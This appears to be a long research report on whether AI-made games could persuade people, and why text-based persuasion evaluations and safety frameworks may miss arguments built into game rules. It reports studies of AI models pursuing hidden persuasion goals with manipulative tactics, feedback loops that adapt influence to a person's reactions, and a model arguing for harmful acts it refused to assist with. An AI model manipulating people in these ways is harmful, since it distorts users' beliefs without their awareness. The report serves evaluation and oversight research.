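Generative AI can write the code for a small persuasive game, play a game's characters live, or generate a scene that someone can walk through. The clearest change for a persuader so far is lower cost. AI can also produce many versions of a game and adjust the game during play, but there is little evidence that this makes games more persuasive.

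The generation method determines how much control the persuader has over the argument. A game written in code has explicit rules, which its author can set and a reviewer can read. A world model has only learned what tends to happen next, so it is harder for a persuader to build a precise claim about cause and effect into its scenes, and for a reviewer to find one.

### Argument machines before language models

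Researchers tried to automate this kind of argument long before language models could write programs. In *Towards Automated Game Design*, Nelson and Mateas worked on software that matched a game's rules to its subject. Given the phrase "shoot a duck", their program could choose a game in which the player aims crosshairs at a frantically moving duck.

Treanor, Blackford and colleagues went further in *Game-O-Matic*, with a tool for journalists, whose employers could rarely afford to hire game designers. Bogost was on the team, and the tool put procedural rhetoric into software. The user draws a diagram of nouns joined by arrows and labels each arrow with one of 17 verbs, such as "needs", "harms" or "arrests". For each verb, Game-O-Matic picks a small pattern of play that could represent it. For example, "A needs B" might mean that A shrinks unless it is touching B. The program then adds a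 way to win, a way to lose and a layout based on an old arcade game, and fixes any conflicts between the parts.

One of the team's examples was a diagram of the Occupy Wall Street protest movement with three claims: police arrest occupiers, occupiers obstruct Wall Street, and Wall Street makes the occupiers grow. At first, "obstruct" meant that Wall Street stopped moving when an occupier touched it. But the program then selected "score 100 points" as the way to win, which required something the player could remove from the screen. So it changed the rule to make Wall Street disappear when touched, scoring 10 points each time. In the finished game, the occupiers eventually fill the screen, overwhelm the police and remove Wall Street without any help from the player.

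Nobody had put that claim in the diagram. Treanor and colleagues think removal is a reasonable form of obstruction and welcome such "novel interpretations". A campaigner might not want them, since delaying a bank and destroying it are different aims. The team planned to test whether players could reconstruct the original diagram from the game, but had not yet done so.

The tool's small library also limited what it could express. For PC Gamer's *The Game-o-matic game making experiment*, a journalist made a game about Barack Obama and used a snowman to represent the working class because there was no suitable picture. The journalist concluded that the tool "lacks the scope for serious political comment".

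### Writing a game as code

A language model isn't limited to a fixed list of player actions. The user describes the subject, the choices and their consequences in ordinary sentences, and the model writes a matching program. *Spec2Game* (Cai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on this task. The models wrote each game in four files, covering what the game keeps track of, what players can do and what happens as a result, what appears on the screen, and how the parts fit together. They produced 3,330 games, including versions of Snake, Tetris and a shop management game.

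The AI systems were good at including the right elements in a game but much worse at making them behave correctly. They averaged 81 out of 100 for the game's elements, 46 for its rules and 44 for its goals and endings. On the 15 basic tasks, 387 of 630 games passed every check of whether the program ran, but 87 of those scored below 60 for how well they followed the description.

Such mistakes are especially serious in a persuasive game because it persuades through its rules. Suppose a model writes the commuting game but leaves out the rule that adds traffic after each car trip. The game runs and looks right, but driving may now be the best choice, which would give players a reason to oppose the bus lane.

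These scores probably understate what a persuader could build in late 2026, because Cai and colleagues didn't let the models run their games and fix the mistakes, as someone with an AI coding tool normally would. A persuasive game can also be much simpler than Tetris, and the crime game's formula takes only one line of code. Larger projects are harder. In *GameCraft-Bench* (2026), which had AI agents build whole games in a game engine, one of the strongest agents scored 55% on core mechanics and 39% on depth of content.

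Anyone who has the code can find the line crime = 100 − 6p − 2s, ask where the 6 came from, and change it and play again. But a company can keep the rules on its own server, so that players see only the results. Even with full access, a reviewer may struggle to find one questionable assumption in thousands of lines.

### Running a game live

A language model can also run a game while someone plays it. The designer writes instructions about the setting, the characters and what each character knows. The player then types or speaks, and the model produces a character's reply or describes what happens next.

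Figueiredo and Elumeze (2025), in *Symbolically Scaffolded Play*, built a detective game called The Interview, in which the language model GPT-4o plays a senior detective and two suspects. Software converts the player's speech to text, sends it to the model and reads the reply aloud. The more detailed of the model's two sets of instructions included rules for the characters' moods. Under these rules, Mark, a suspect who has falsely confessed, starts out anxious. He becomes defensive if the player says "you're lying" and more cooperative if the player offers help.

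Ten people played with both the detailed and the minimal instructions and reported no reliable difference in the experience, though a study this small could easily miss one. Figueiredo and Elumeze then restructured the detailed instructions and had an AI model judge the results. The senior detective became more consistent, but the suspects became less believable. A persuader who wants characters to stick to a message may have to accept duller conversation.

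A language model running a game can make exceptions, like the shop clerk in Bogost's example and unlike the website. One player may be told that patrols cut crime, and another may get a different result by arguing with the model. Reviewers who read the model's instructions still can't tell what every player will experience.

Designers can avoid much of this problem by using the model for a narrower task. In the puzzle game *IF:CARGO* (Hsu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), players control robots by typing if–then rules in their own words. The language model only translates each rule into a fixed format, and ordinary code carries it out. Two-thirds of the 24 people who tested the game saw the AI as a translator. A persuasive game built this way could let players express themselves freely while keeping its causal claims in code that a reviewer can read.

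### Generating a scene frame by frame

World models can produce a scene without written rules or a 3D model of the scenery. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, starts from a text description (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, *Genie 3*, 2025). As the user moves, the model generates each new frame from the description, the user's actions and what it has already shown. It produces 24 frames a second at 720p, roughly the resolution of basic high-definition television. Scenes stay largely consistent for a few minutes, and the model can keep track of places the user saw up to a minute earlier. Users can also change the scene by typing in an event, such as a change in the weather or a new character.

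Google began selling access to its AI world model in 2026 through Project Genie, as part of a $250-a-month subscription. PC Gamer's *Google's new AI 'world model' has seemingly spooked videogame investors* quotes The Verge calling the result "much worse than an actual handcrafted video game".

Genie 4, announced in October 2026, adds sound and characters who can talk to the user. According to Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, a separate Gemini model breaks a complicated request into steps, monitors the scene and changes the steps if the user asks for something unplanned. Gangwar reports that scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes, while Google DeepMind's own page, *Genie 4*, gives a limit of around a minute of continuous interaction and warns that details can drift. A minute or two is long enough to show someone a flooded street, but too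 short for an argument that builds over many rounds, like the one in the commuting game.

World models and other video generators also struggle with rules that depend on something out of sight. In *State World Models*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 pairs of cases with the same opening picture and action but a different hidden fact. For example, a chest should open only if the player has a key, and the player has it in one case but not the other. Even when the prompt included the hidden fact and the rule, the two best of the 11 systems tested each got both endings right in only 32% of pairs. They got about two-thirds of individual endings right, but they often showed the same ending in both cases. The test did not include Genie.

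Telling one of those two systems exactly how each clip should end raised its score to 64%. When Zhang and colleagues instead used ordinary code to work out each outcome and had the same video model illustrate it using reference images, the score reached 92%. However, this system generates a clip of a few seconds for each action, so it works more like a turn-based game than a place to walk around in.

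Other researchers are combining code and video in similar ways. *Programmable World Model* (2026) tracks the state of the world in an external game engine and reports that this is more reliable than using the video model to track it. In *WorldRuler*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) store the world's rules and state together, so a gate opened out of sight is already open when the player first sees it. They say earlier world models did too little to make scenes follow user-defined rules over time.

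With a system like these, a designer could use the crime game's formula to run a realistic-looking city. A reviewer could read the formula but would still need to check the pictures, because the code might determine how much crime there is while the video model determines what the criminals look like. Players could learn something from the criminals' appearance that is nowhere in the code.

A world model without such code is better suited to showing what a situation might look like than to arguing about how a system works. Typed events can blur this distinction, because a player who cuts the police budget and then sees a riot can't tell whether the cut caused it or the designer typed in a request for one.

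### What changes for a persuader

Being able to build something is different from persuading people with it, so the table rates the two separately.

| Possible change | Can AI do it? | Does it help a persuader? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower cost | Demonstrated for simple games | Plausible |
| Many versions | Demonstrated for simple games | Plausible |
| Fitting a game to the individual | Plausible | Plausible |
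| Adjusting a game during play | Demonstrated in conversations and short scenes | Speculative |

No human programmer wrote Cai and colleagues' 3,330 games, which shows how far AI has reduced the work of making them. Hobbyists are also using AI to alter existing games. VGC's *AI game mashup videos on social media spark debate and backlash* (2026) describes how they used Claude Opus 5.5 to decompile pairs of commercial games, then overlaid characters from one game on the other. Firing a bow in Minecraft, for example, makes its hero appear to fire one in Elden Ring. One modder complained that there was "nothing creative" about the results, but propaganda doesn't have to be creative. The White House Arcade got plenty of attention with rules borrowed from Tetris and Snake.

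The White House and the US Army could already afford to make games. Cheaper production matters more to a local campaign or a scammer, who previously might not have made one. They still have to get people to play, and if everyone can make games cheaply, each game will face more competition for players' time.

AI also makes it easy to vary a game. Cai and colleagues wrote nine variants of each basic game, usually by changing one rule. The six models built these variants about as well as the originals, scoring lower in 47 of 90 comparisons and higher in 43.

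A campaign could test many versions and keep the most persuasive one, but it would need many players to find it. It would need about 1,600 players per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two versions from players' final answers. Testing 20 versions would take about 32,000 people, all willing to answer questions about their opinions. A small group could make far more versions than it could properly compare.

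A campaign could also use different versions of a game to make contradictory arguments. It could send one neighbourhood a crime game in which patrols work best and another a version in which youth services do. Each game would make sense on its own, so a journalist who examined only one would not notice the contradiction.

A language model could tailor the commuting game even more closely to one player by using their own route to work and working hours. There is little direct evidence on whether this would make the game more persuasive. The elaboration likelihood model suggests that a more personal game would help a strong argument but hurt a weak one. The player may also become suspicious about how the designer knew where they live.

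### Rosenberg's feedback loop

The computer scientist Louis Rosenberg is most worried about AI that adjusts how it influences someone while they are using it. In *The Manipulation Problem* (2023), he warned that people would unwittingly talk to AI agents designed to sell them products, spread misinformation or get personal information out of them.

The argument draws on control theory, the study of systems that use feedback to reach a target. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with the setting and turns the heating on or off. An AI system could similarly try to influence someone, detect their reaction, change its approach and try again. Rosenberg's *Like it or not, AI is learning how to influence you* compares today's targeted messages to buckshot and interactive agents to "heat-seeking missiles".

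Immersive scenes could make such a loop harder to notice. *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which someone in a coffeehouse overhears a couple praising their new car. The couple are virtual, and an advertiser has placed them there for that one listener.

The technical parts of this loop already exist. Genie 4 can revise a scene in response to the user, and chatbots adapt to what people say. But adaptation alone doesn't explain why the AI outperformed elite debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, because the debaters could also respond to objections.

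A persuader can't easily tell whether a game has changed players' beliefs, because the game can record clicks, words and pauses but can't measure beliefs directly. Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* that how much people wrote and how long they stayed were more closely related to how the experience felt than to what they learned. A system that adjusts the game to increase these measures might only make it more enjoyable, and in Jacobs's study, players who had more fun changed their attitudes less. The persuader could keep asking players for their opinions, but that would make the game's purpose obvious.

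The possible gain from a feedback loop also depends on how much players differ in which argument works best on them. Suppose a game can use either of two arguments, and for each player one shifts opinion by 6 points and the other by 2. If the same argument works best on everyone, the designer can use it every time and a feedback loop adds nothing. If each argument works best on half the players, giving everyone the same one produces an average shift of 4 points, while giving each player the better one would produce 6. A real system would achieve less than 6, because it would have to use part of a short session to work out which argument suits the player.

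Velez and colleagues' covert chatbot had a weak effect, which is a further reason to doubt Rosenberg's claim. But the result doesn't refute it, because the chatbot wasn't built to optimise its tactics from each person's reactions. A more direct test would compare players whose game adjusts to their own reactions with players whose game repeats adjustments made for someone else.

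## Does an AI-made game persuade more than an AI essay or chatbot?

There is no good evidence that AI-made games persuade more than AI essays or chatbots. Only one published experiment seems to have compared an AI-run game with both. The chatbot did best and the game usually did worst, but only 43 people took part. Much larger experiments have shown that AI can persuade people very effectively with text alone, so a game would have to be very persuasive to do better.

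### How persuasive is AI text?

The best measurements come from Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on political attitudes, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals with an AI or a human, typically for about 14 minutes. Compared with a neutral chat, AI moved opinions by 13 to 14 points out of 100, depending on which experiments the researchers combined. Members of the public moved them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite debaters by 8.3.

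The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded people, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Their average rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement could have been due to chance, and AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

Talking to an AI also persuades people more than reading a short message from one, as Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025). Their three experiments had 76,977 participants, some of whom read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o's messages shifted opinions by 6.1 points, and its conversations by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 3.6. But the conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and most people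 can read 200 words in about one minute. The AI had time to make many more points in a conversation, so its ability to respond to people may not explain the difference.

In a smaller experiment, *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people who chatted with an AI did not change their opinions significantly more than people who read static statements. The estimated difference was 0.12 points on a five-point scale, or about 3 points out of 100. This is close to the earlier result, but the margin of error runs from roughly −5 to 12 points out of 100. The measure counted opinion changes in either direction. The chatbots' stated positions changed far more than the people's did.

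Persuasive games seem to have had smaller effects than AI conversations, as far as the two can be compared. If opinions in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had a standard deviation of 25 points, which is a guess, the AI's effect would be about 0.55 standard deviations. Kolek, Ropovik and colleagues found an average effect of 0.24 for narrative games. However, most of those games predate generative AI, and they dealt with different subjects.

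### Counting claims

AI's advantage over people appears to come largely from how much information it can deliver. The elite debaters took 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to short messages at human speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of zero points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

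Slowing the AI down also cut the number of fact-checkable claims it made, from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, this number, known as claim density, accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive impact (R² = 0.89). The relationship was logarithmic, so going from five claims to ten was associated with about as much extra persuasion as going from ten to twenty.

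But the slowed AI differed from the normal one in other ways. People had to wait for its replies, and they enjoyed the conversation less and felt less understood, although their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell even more. The debaters' results also suggest that persuasion depends on more than the number of claims. Coaching led them to make 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of fewer than five, yet they persuaded people as well as the slowed AI did with 12.

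False claims could persuade too. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well (R² = 0.75) than the total number of claims, and participants were bad at noticing when a persuader had made something up.

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the AI different instructions. When told to provide facts and evidence, it shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 under the basic instruction to be as persuasive as it could. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion on average. None of the other strategies, including storytelling, beat the basic instruction by more than 1.4 points. This isn't encouraging for games that rely on a story, though hearing a story from a chatbot is different from playing through one.

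If persuasion comes from claims, a game is at a disadvantage because it spends much of its time on scenery, characters and choices. Suppose a chatbot makes 25 claims in ten minutes and a game makes five. At 0.3 points per claim, the game's effect would be 6 points smaller. The game would have to make up the difference another way, such as by getting players to discover a conclusion through its rules.

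### Actions and lasting effects

A game could change attitudes less than a chatbot does and still get more people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that AI conversations raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points. But across two experiments with 14,779 people, it found no evidence that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most. Herrera and colleagues' headset experiment on homelessness showed a similar mismatch between attitudes and behaviour.

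Claim density may also matter less for getting people to act. Hackenburg and colleagues note that conversations packed with information have been less effective at getting people to take political action. To get people to donate to Save the Children, they told the AI to explain what a donation would achieve. The AI raised donations by 21 pence out of a possible £1, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers.

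Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations with the AI. Among those who answered, the effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable. A game could therefore persuade people less at first but more in the long run. If it shifted opinions by 6 points and kept half of that effect, the remaining 3 points would exceed the conversation's 1.9. Nobody has tested whether the effects of AI-made games last this well.

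### The PersuLab experiment

Alavi and colleagues made the only direct comparison, using a system called PersuLab. They recruited 45 people, mostly aged 18 to 34, through university advertisements and word of mouth, and analysed results from 43. Each person got one topic, either recycling or public transport, in one of three formats: an essay, a chatbot conversation or a text-based game. The same language model, GPT-4.1, generated all three.

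The researchers kept the information the same across the essay, chatbot and game. For each topic they chose five arguments, each with a supporting fact, such as that recycling aluminium uses up to 95% less energy than making it new. They checked that every essay contained all five facts. In the chatbot and the game, software tracked which facts had come up and gave the model the remaining ones. Participants couldn't end the session until they had seen all five.

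Participants said afterwards whether the session had changed their views, and took a five-question quiz on the facts 24 hours later.

| Measure | Essay | Chatbot | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic now seemed more important | 29% | 79% | 14% |
| Stronger belief that the behaviour makes a difference | 57% | 69% | 36% |
| Stronger intention to act | 29% | 29% | 21% |
| How convincing the arguments were (out of 5) | 3.92 | 4.08 | 3.38 |
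| Trust in the information (out of 5) | 3.50 | 3.64 | 3.27 |
| How much they felt they had learned (out of 5) | 4.07 | 4.29 | 3.30 |
| Correct quiz answers a day later (out of 5) | 2.07 | 2.93 | 2.60 |

The chatbot did significantly better than both the essay and the game at making the topic seem more important. Players also felt they had learned significantly less than chatbot users did. The differences in belief, intention and quiz scores were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that people remember more from a game than from an essay. Players felt they had learned less than chatbot users but didn't score significantly lower on the quiz, which suggests that people can be poor judges of what they have learned.

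The game may have done badly partly because players found it unrealistic. Seven players raised concerns about realism, compared with four chatbot users and none of the essay readers. One player said the outcomes of their choices felt "positive and smooth". This fits the EnerCities experiment, in which players found the information less credible than the slideshow group did.

The game also delivered information slowly. In an average session, the chatbot wrote 534 words (about 107 per fact) and the game wrote 1,892 (about 378 per fact). In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI also wrote roughly 1,900 words per conversation, but it made 37 claims. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since the game may have made claims beyond the five its researchers tracked, but they fit the idea that a story dilutes an argument.

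Players usually picked one of the game's suggested actions, so they typed an average of only 41 words per session, compared with 151 for chatbot users. The chatbot therefore gave people more opportunity to persuade themselves. That could help explain why the chatbot made the topics seem more important, but the experiment didn't test this.

### What PersuLab can't show

With 14 or 15 people per format, the experiment would usually have missed even a fairly large effect. The chatbot's 79% is about 11 people, and the essay and the game differ by only about two. A repeat could easily put the game ahead of the essay.

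The participants also had little room to change. Most already recycled often or used public transport regularly, and many said the session had only reinforced what they thought. A format that works on people who agree with the message may not work on people who reject it. Someone who dislikes being lectured about recycling might argue with a chatbot but go along with a game.

Alavi and colleagues measured attitude change by asking people whether their views had changed, rather than by asking the same question before and after and comparing the answers. People may not remember what they thought half an hour earlier, and someone who enjoyed a friendly conversation may say, out of politeness, that it influenced them. The 79% therefore can't be compared with the 13 to 14 points in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

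The most important limit is that the game barely used its rules to argue. In one example, the player is Alex, who arrives at city hall shortly before a vote on transport and reads in a folder that public transport can halve a person's travel emissions. The player then decides to pick up litter, and a volunteer asks Alex to tell people the same fact. The software showed players this fact whatever they did.

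In the hypothetical commuting game, by contrast, players learn about congestion by causing it. PersuLab tests whether facts are more persuasive in an interactive story, and for this small group they probably weren't. PersuLab provides almost no evidence about AI-made games that use procedural rhetoric.

The game was also text-only and, according to the researchers, wordy. Better writing, pictures or a more realistic plot might have improved its results. PersuLab is a fair test of one modest game, but AI models were already making more ambitious ones by late 2026.

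### Talking characters

Other recent experiments have tested features an AI-made game might include, such as a character with a voice. They come closer to testing a game than experiments with ordinary chatbots do, but none of them tests a game's rules.

*OceanChat* (Pataranutaporn, 2025) compared three ways of teaching 900 people about the ocean. Some read scientific information with pictures, some read a first-person story by a sea creature, and some talked to an AI playing the creature. The conversations increased people's intentions to act and their preference for sustainable products more than the two static versions did. One of the static versions was also narrated by a sea creature, so the character alone can't explain the result. But no group talked to an ordinary chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether a chatbot persuades people more when it plays a character.

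In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) randomly assigned 576 Americans to a spoken conversation with one of four animated characters, a typed conversation with a chatbot, or no conversation. The characters were a beluga whale, imitations of Greta Thunberg and Emma Watson, and an unnamed woman. Before and after, participants chose one product from each of four pairs in a simulated shop, where one product in each pair had less packaging.

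All four characters led people to choose more low-packaging products than the text chatbot did. The fairest comparison is between the chatbot and the unnamed woman, since neither had a special identity or persuasive strategy. People who talked to the woman chose on average 0.40 more low-packaging products out of four than people who used the chatbot (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.67). The chatbot had no effect on choices compared with no conversation.

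That is the best evidence so far that something other than text can make an AI more persuasive, but the text chatbot was a weak baseline. All the AIs had the same facts about packaging, but the researchers let them bring up only one comparison, about refills, and give other figures only when someone asked. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI persuaded people by supplying many facts, which this chatbot wasn't allowed to do. A talking character might do much worse against a chatbot that could use all its evidence.

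None of the conversations significantly changed how much people said they would donate, their willingness to share climate information or their support for climate policies. Only the conversation with the whale significantly improved general attitudes to the environment compared with no conversation. Nobody bought or received any products, so even the shopping result may not carry over to real shops.

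The whale's influence on product choice was still detectable about two months later. But only half of the participants came back, and some had talked to their character again in between, so this doesn't show that one conversation had a lasting effect.

### Voices, headsets and interactive fiction

Several other experiments have used interactive AI without a comparable text version. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), 616 people either talked aloud with an AI about feminism or recorded their own views, but nobody typed. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) tested both speech and typing, and AI was more persuasive than control conversations in both. But only 24 people used speech, and they could also read a transcript as they talked. Neither experiment can show whether an AI persuades people more by talking than by writing.

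In *A Day in Their Shoes* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which is much closer to a game, 100 participants used GPT-4o to play through a day as a janitor, firefighter, police officer or caregiver, choosing what to do and seeing the consequences. They said they understood the job better afterwards and reported high empathy. But everyone played, so an essay about the same jobs might have worked just as well. Some participants also said the stories unintentionally reinforced stereotypes.

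In virtual reality, an AI character may be more engaging than a text chatbot without making people think harder about what it tells them. In *Who Explains Privacy Policies to Me?* (2026), 21 people browsed a virtual reality app store with help from either a text chatbot or an AI character with a body. The character made some users more interested and gave them a sense of company, but the text chatbot was better for careful reading and reflection. However, the AI was giving privacy advice rather than trying to persuade anyone.

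*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examined Rosenberg's feedback loop in a headset. Each of 24 people had four spoken conversations with an AI that argued against their opinions. In two of the four, the headset secretly or openly sent measurements of the person's heart rate and pupil size to the AI. When people didn't know about the measurements, they rated the AI's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 if it received them and 2.33 if it didn't. Across the whole experiment, opinions moved towards the AI's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without.

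This gives Rosenberg's worry some support, but the AI may not have needed the body signals. The researchers gave it the signals along with instructions to work out how the person was feeling and choose a suitable tone, and they removed both together. The AI also asked fewer questions when it had both, so it may have persuaded people by sounding more certain. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the AI the same instructions with someone else's heart rate.

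## Why might text-based evaluations miss this channel?

Most evaluations of AI persuasion look at what a model writes to someone, so they can miss an argument the model has built into the rules of a game. A text test may still be good enough for estimating how persuasive a model is, because text already persuades people strongly and there is little evidence that other formats do much better. It is less suitable for testing whether a model would help someone build a manipulative game, or for spotting such a game once it exists.

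### How evaluators test persuasion

In the most direct kind of test, researchers measure whether talking to a model changes people's minds. Akbulut and colleagues ran such a test in a manipulation study that Google DeepMind (2026) announced in March. They tested Gemini 3 Pro with 3,590 people in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. Participants first used a 0 to 100 scale to give their view of a public policy, divide an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or choose between two food supplements. About a third then read one-sided information cards. The rest exchanged at least five rounds of typed messages with the model, which had a hidden goal, such as getting them to oppose the policy. The researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics with half of this group. With the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

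Participants then answered the same question again and had a chance to act on their answer, for example by signing a petition or donating part of their bonus payment. The charities, funds and supplements were all fictitious, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

The model influenced people more than the cards did on finance and, less strongly, on public policy. It did worst on health, where people who talked to the version without manipulative instructions were less likely than card readers to become surer of their original view. An AI judge checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt. It found at least one in 30.3% of the model's messages when the model had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it didn't. But the two versions were about equally persuasive on policy, and appeals to fear or guilt were associated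 with less persuasion.

Results from one country were also a poor guide to another. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. If results change this much with the subject or the country, evaluators should be cautious about applying a result from a chat window to a game. Akbulut and colleagues point out that they tested only text and did not study the use of AI to make manipulative content.

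Recruiting thousands of people is expensive, and researchers can't ethically try to talk them into violence. Many benchmarks, or standardised tests, therefore use a second AI model to play the person being persuaded. For *A Thousand Faces*, Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou (2026) created 1,000 characters across 200 topics and gave each one experiences that explain their opinion. In one illustration, two people find camping exhausting. One remembers a leaking tent, and the other remembers doing all the shopping, driving and cooking, so offering a better tent should persuade only the first.

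These characters were hard to persuade. When DeepSeek played both sides, its best strategy succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 89% to 100% on three older benchmarks. However, an attempt on the new benchmark succeeds only if the character accepts the claim fully and without conditions, so stricter marking may explain some of the gap. The result also depended on which model played the audience and judged the outcome. DeepSeek's simplest approach persuaded 25% of the characters when GPT-5 nano had those roles and 5% when a version of Qwen did. Without a matching test on real people, we can't tell which figure is more accurate.

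*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which tests whether a model is willing to persuade, regardless of whether it succeeds. The model is instructed to argue for 600 statements, ranging from harmless facts to incitement to mass murder, with a simulated person who disagrees, usually for three rounds. Another AI decides whether each message is an attempt to persuade. Its decisions matched those of human judges 84% of the time, but it was much worse at judging how strong an attempt was, and did no better than chance on a 100-step scale.

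Kowal and colleagues found that some models would argue for acts they refused to help with. On the 100 most harmful topics, GPT-4o tried to persuade the simulated person 59 times, but refused every direct request for help with the same acts. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent. Still, the result shows that a safeguard against one kind of request may not cover a closely related one.

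Some researchers have gone beyond text. For *PVP*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 28,454 still images with messages such as "Do not smoke", and 2,521 people in South Korea rated how strongly the images motivated them. Pictures about slowing down near pedestrians had the highest average rating, 8.19 out of 10, and pictures promoting squats had the lowest, 1.70. The squat rating may reflect how people felt about squats as much as how good the pictures were. Kim and colleagues didn't check whether anyone drove more slowly, and a still image can't respond to the viewer as a game does.

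### What safety frameworks cover

AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe the severe risks they test for and how they will respond. None of the three main documents relevant to persuasion sets a firm limit on it.

OpenAI included persuasion in an early version of its Preparedness Framework, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It removed persuasion in April 2025, promising a sharper focus on the most important risks in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi quotes the company's explanation that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", which rest on a specific definition of severe harm. OpenAI added that many of these risks need solutions across society. Zvi found this unconvincing. In Fortune (2025), Shyam Krishna of the research organisation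 RAND Europe suggested that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. OpenAI was still using the framework in August 2026, when it applied it to a model called Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI has a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was written to meet Californian and European rules and does include harmful manipulation. It describes three levels of risk for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control over AI, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring how people use a model may work better than testing it before release.

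Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for manipulation, which Google calls exploratory. A model reaches it if the model can substantially and systematically change beliefs and behaviour "over the course of interactions with the model" in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. A game with characters run live by a language model would fit this wording. A game that the model writes once and people play on someone else's website might not, because the players never interact with the model.

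The EU's voluntary code of practice, which helps companies comply with the AI Act, comes closest to covering games. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, available in English from the Future of Life Institute, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies must consider for their most advanced models. The definition covers distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or powerful decision-makers, especially over several exchanges or in ways that people can't reasonably detect.

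The code also asks companies to test models in conditions that match their expected use, including the tools they will have, and to match the skills of people likely to misuse them. A company that sells its model as a coding assistant knows that some customers will make games with it. Under a strict reading, testing that model only in conversation would not be enough. The company could reply that the code also lets it scale its effort to the risk, and that nobody has shown that persuasive games are a severe risk.

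### The case for a blind spot

The evaluations by Akbulut, Zhuang and Kowal all study messages that a model writes to one person, real or simulated. A game written by a model is a program that thousands of people could play without the model's further involvement. Making a good game also takes different skills from arguing well. The models that Cai and colleagues tested were much better at including the right elements in a game than at making its rules work. A model could therefore argue very well but design persuasive games poorly, or the reverse.

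Fact-checking is also harder. Evaluators can count and check the factual claims that seem to make AI conversations persuasive, but in the crime game the argument for patrols is in the formula's numbers, so a fact-checker who read every caption might find nothing false.

For the same reason, software that analyses only a game's words can't tell which side the rules favour. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Index*, score English text for 15 aspects of persuasive language, such as evidence, politeness and urgency. They mostly do this by counting words and phrases from lists, and convert the count into a score with the formula

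score = 1 − e^(−0.5r)

where r is the number of matches per 100 words or so. Suppose the crime game's captions contain two linking words such as "because" or "therefore" in every 100. The score for that feature is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 0.63. Swapping the two numbers in the game's formula would not change that score.

Evaluators can miss the slant in a game or simulation when they apply methods developed for conversations and give the judge, human or AI, only the words. They could find it by reading the code or comparing the results of several playthroughs. Gong and colleagues designed their tool for written arguments, so missing this kind of slant isn't a flaw in it.

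A request for a game may not look like a request to persuade. Someone could ask for a budget game in which patrols cut crime by 6 and youth services cut it by 2, without mentioning politics. The request could come from a teacher, a hobbyist or a campaign, and refusing it would usually be a mistake. Kowal and colleagues define a persuasion attempt broadly enough to include a game made to shape beliefs, but they explicitly instruct the model to persuade someone. Their finding about GPT-4o makes it plausible that safeguards depend on how people phrase a request. But both requests they compared were openly harmful, so the finding can't show how models respond to one that looks innocent.

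The model might even set the game's numbers itself. If someone asks for "a realistic game about crime", the model has to set how well patrols work, and it could slant the game without anyone intending it. A test that looks for persuasive intent would miss this slant, although the slant could affect players just as much as a deliberate one.

Short tests may also end before a game has had much effect. Suppose a game's cities have a 5% chance of a riot each round, but only if the player has cut the police budget. A player who makes the cut has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of seeing no riot in the next ten rounds, and a less than 1% chance of seeing none in 100. A ten-round experiment would mostly measure the reactions of people who had not yet encountered the game's main argument. Longer exposure doesn't always help a persuader, though, as Velez and colleagues found with their eight-week covert chatbot.

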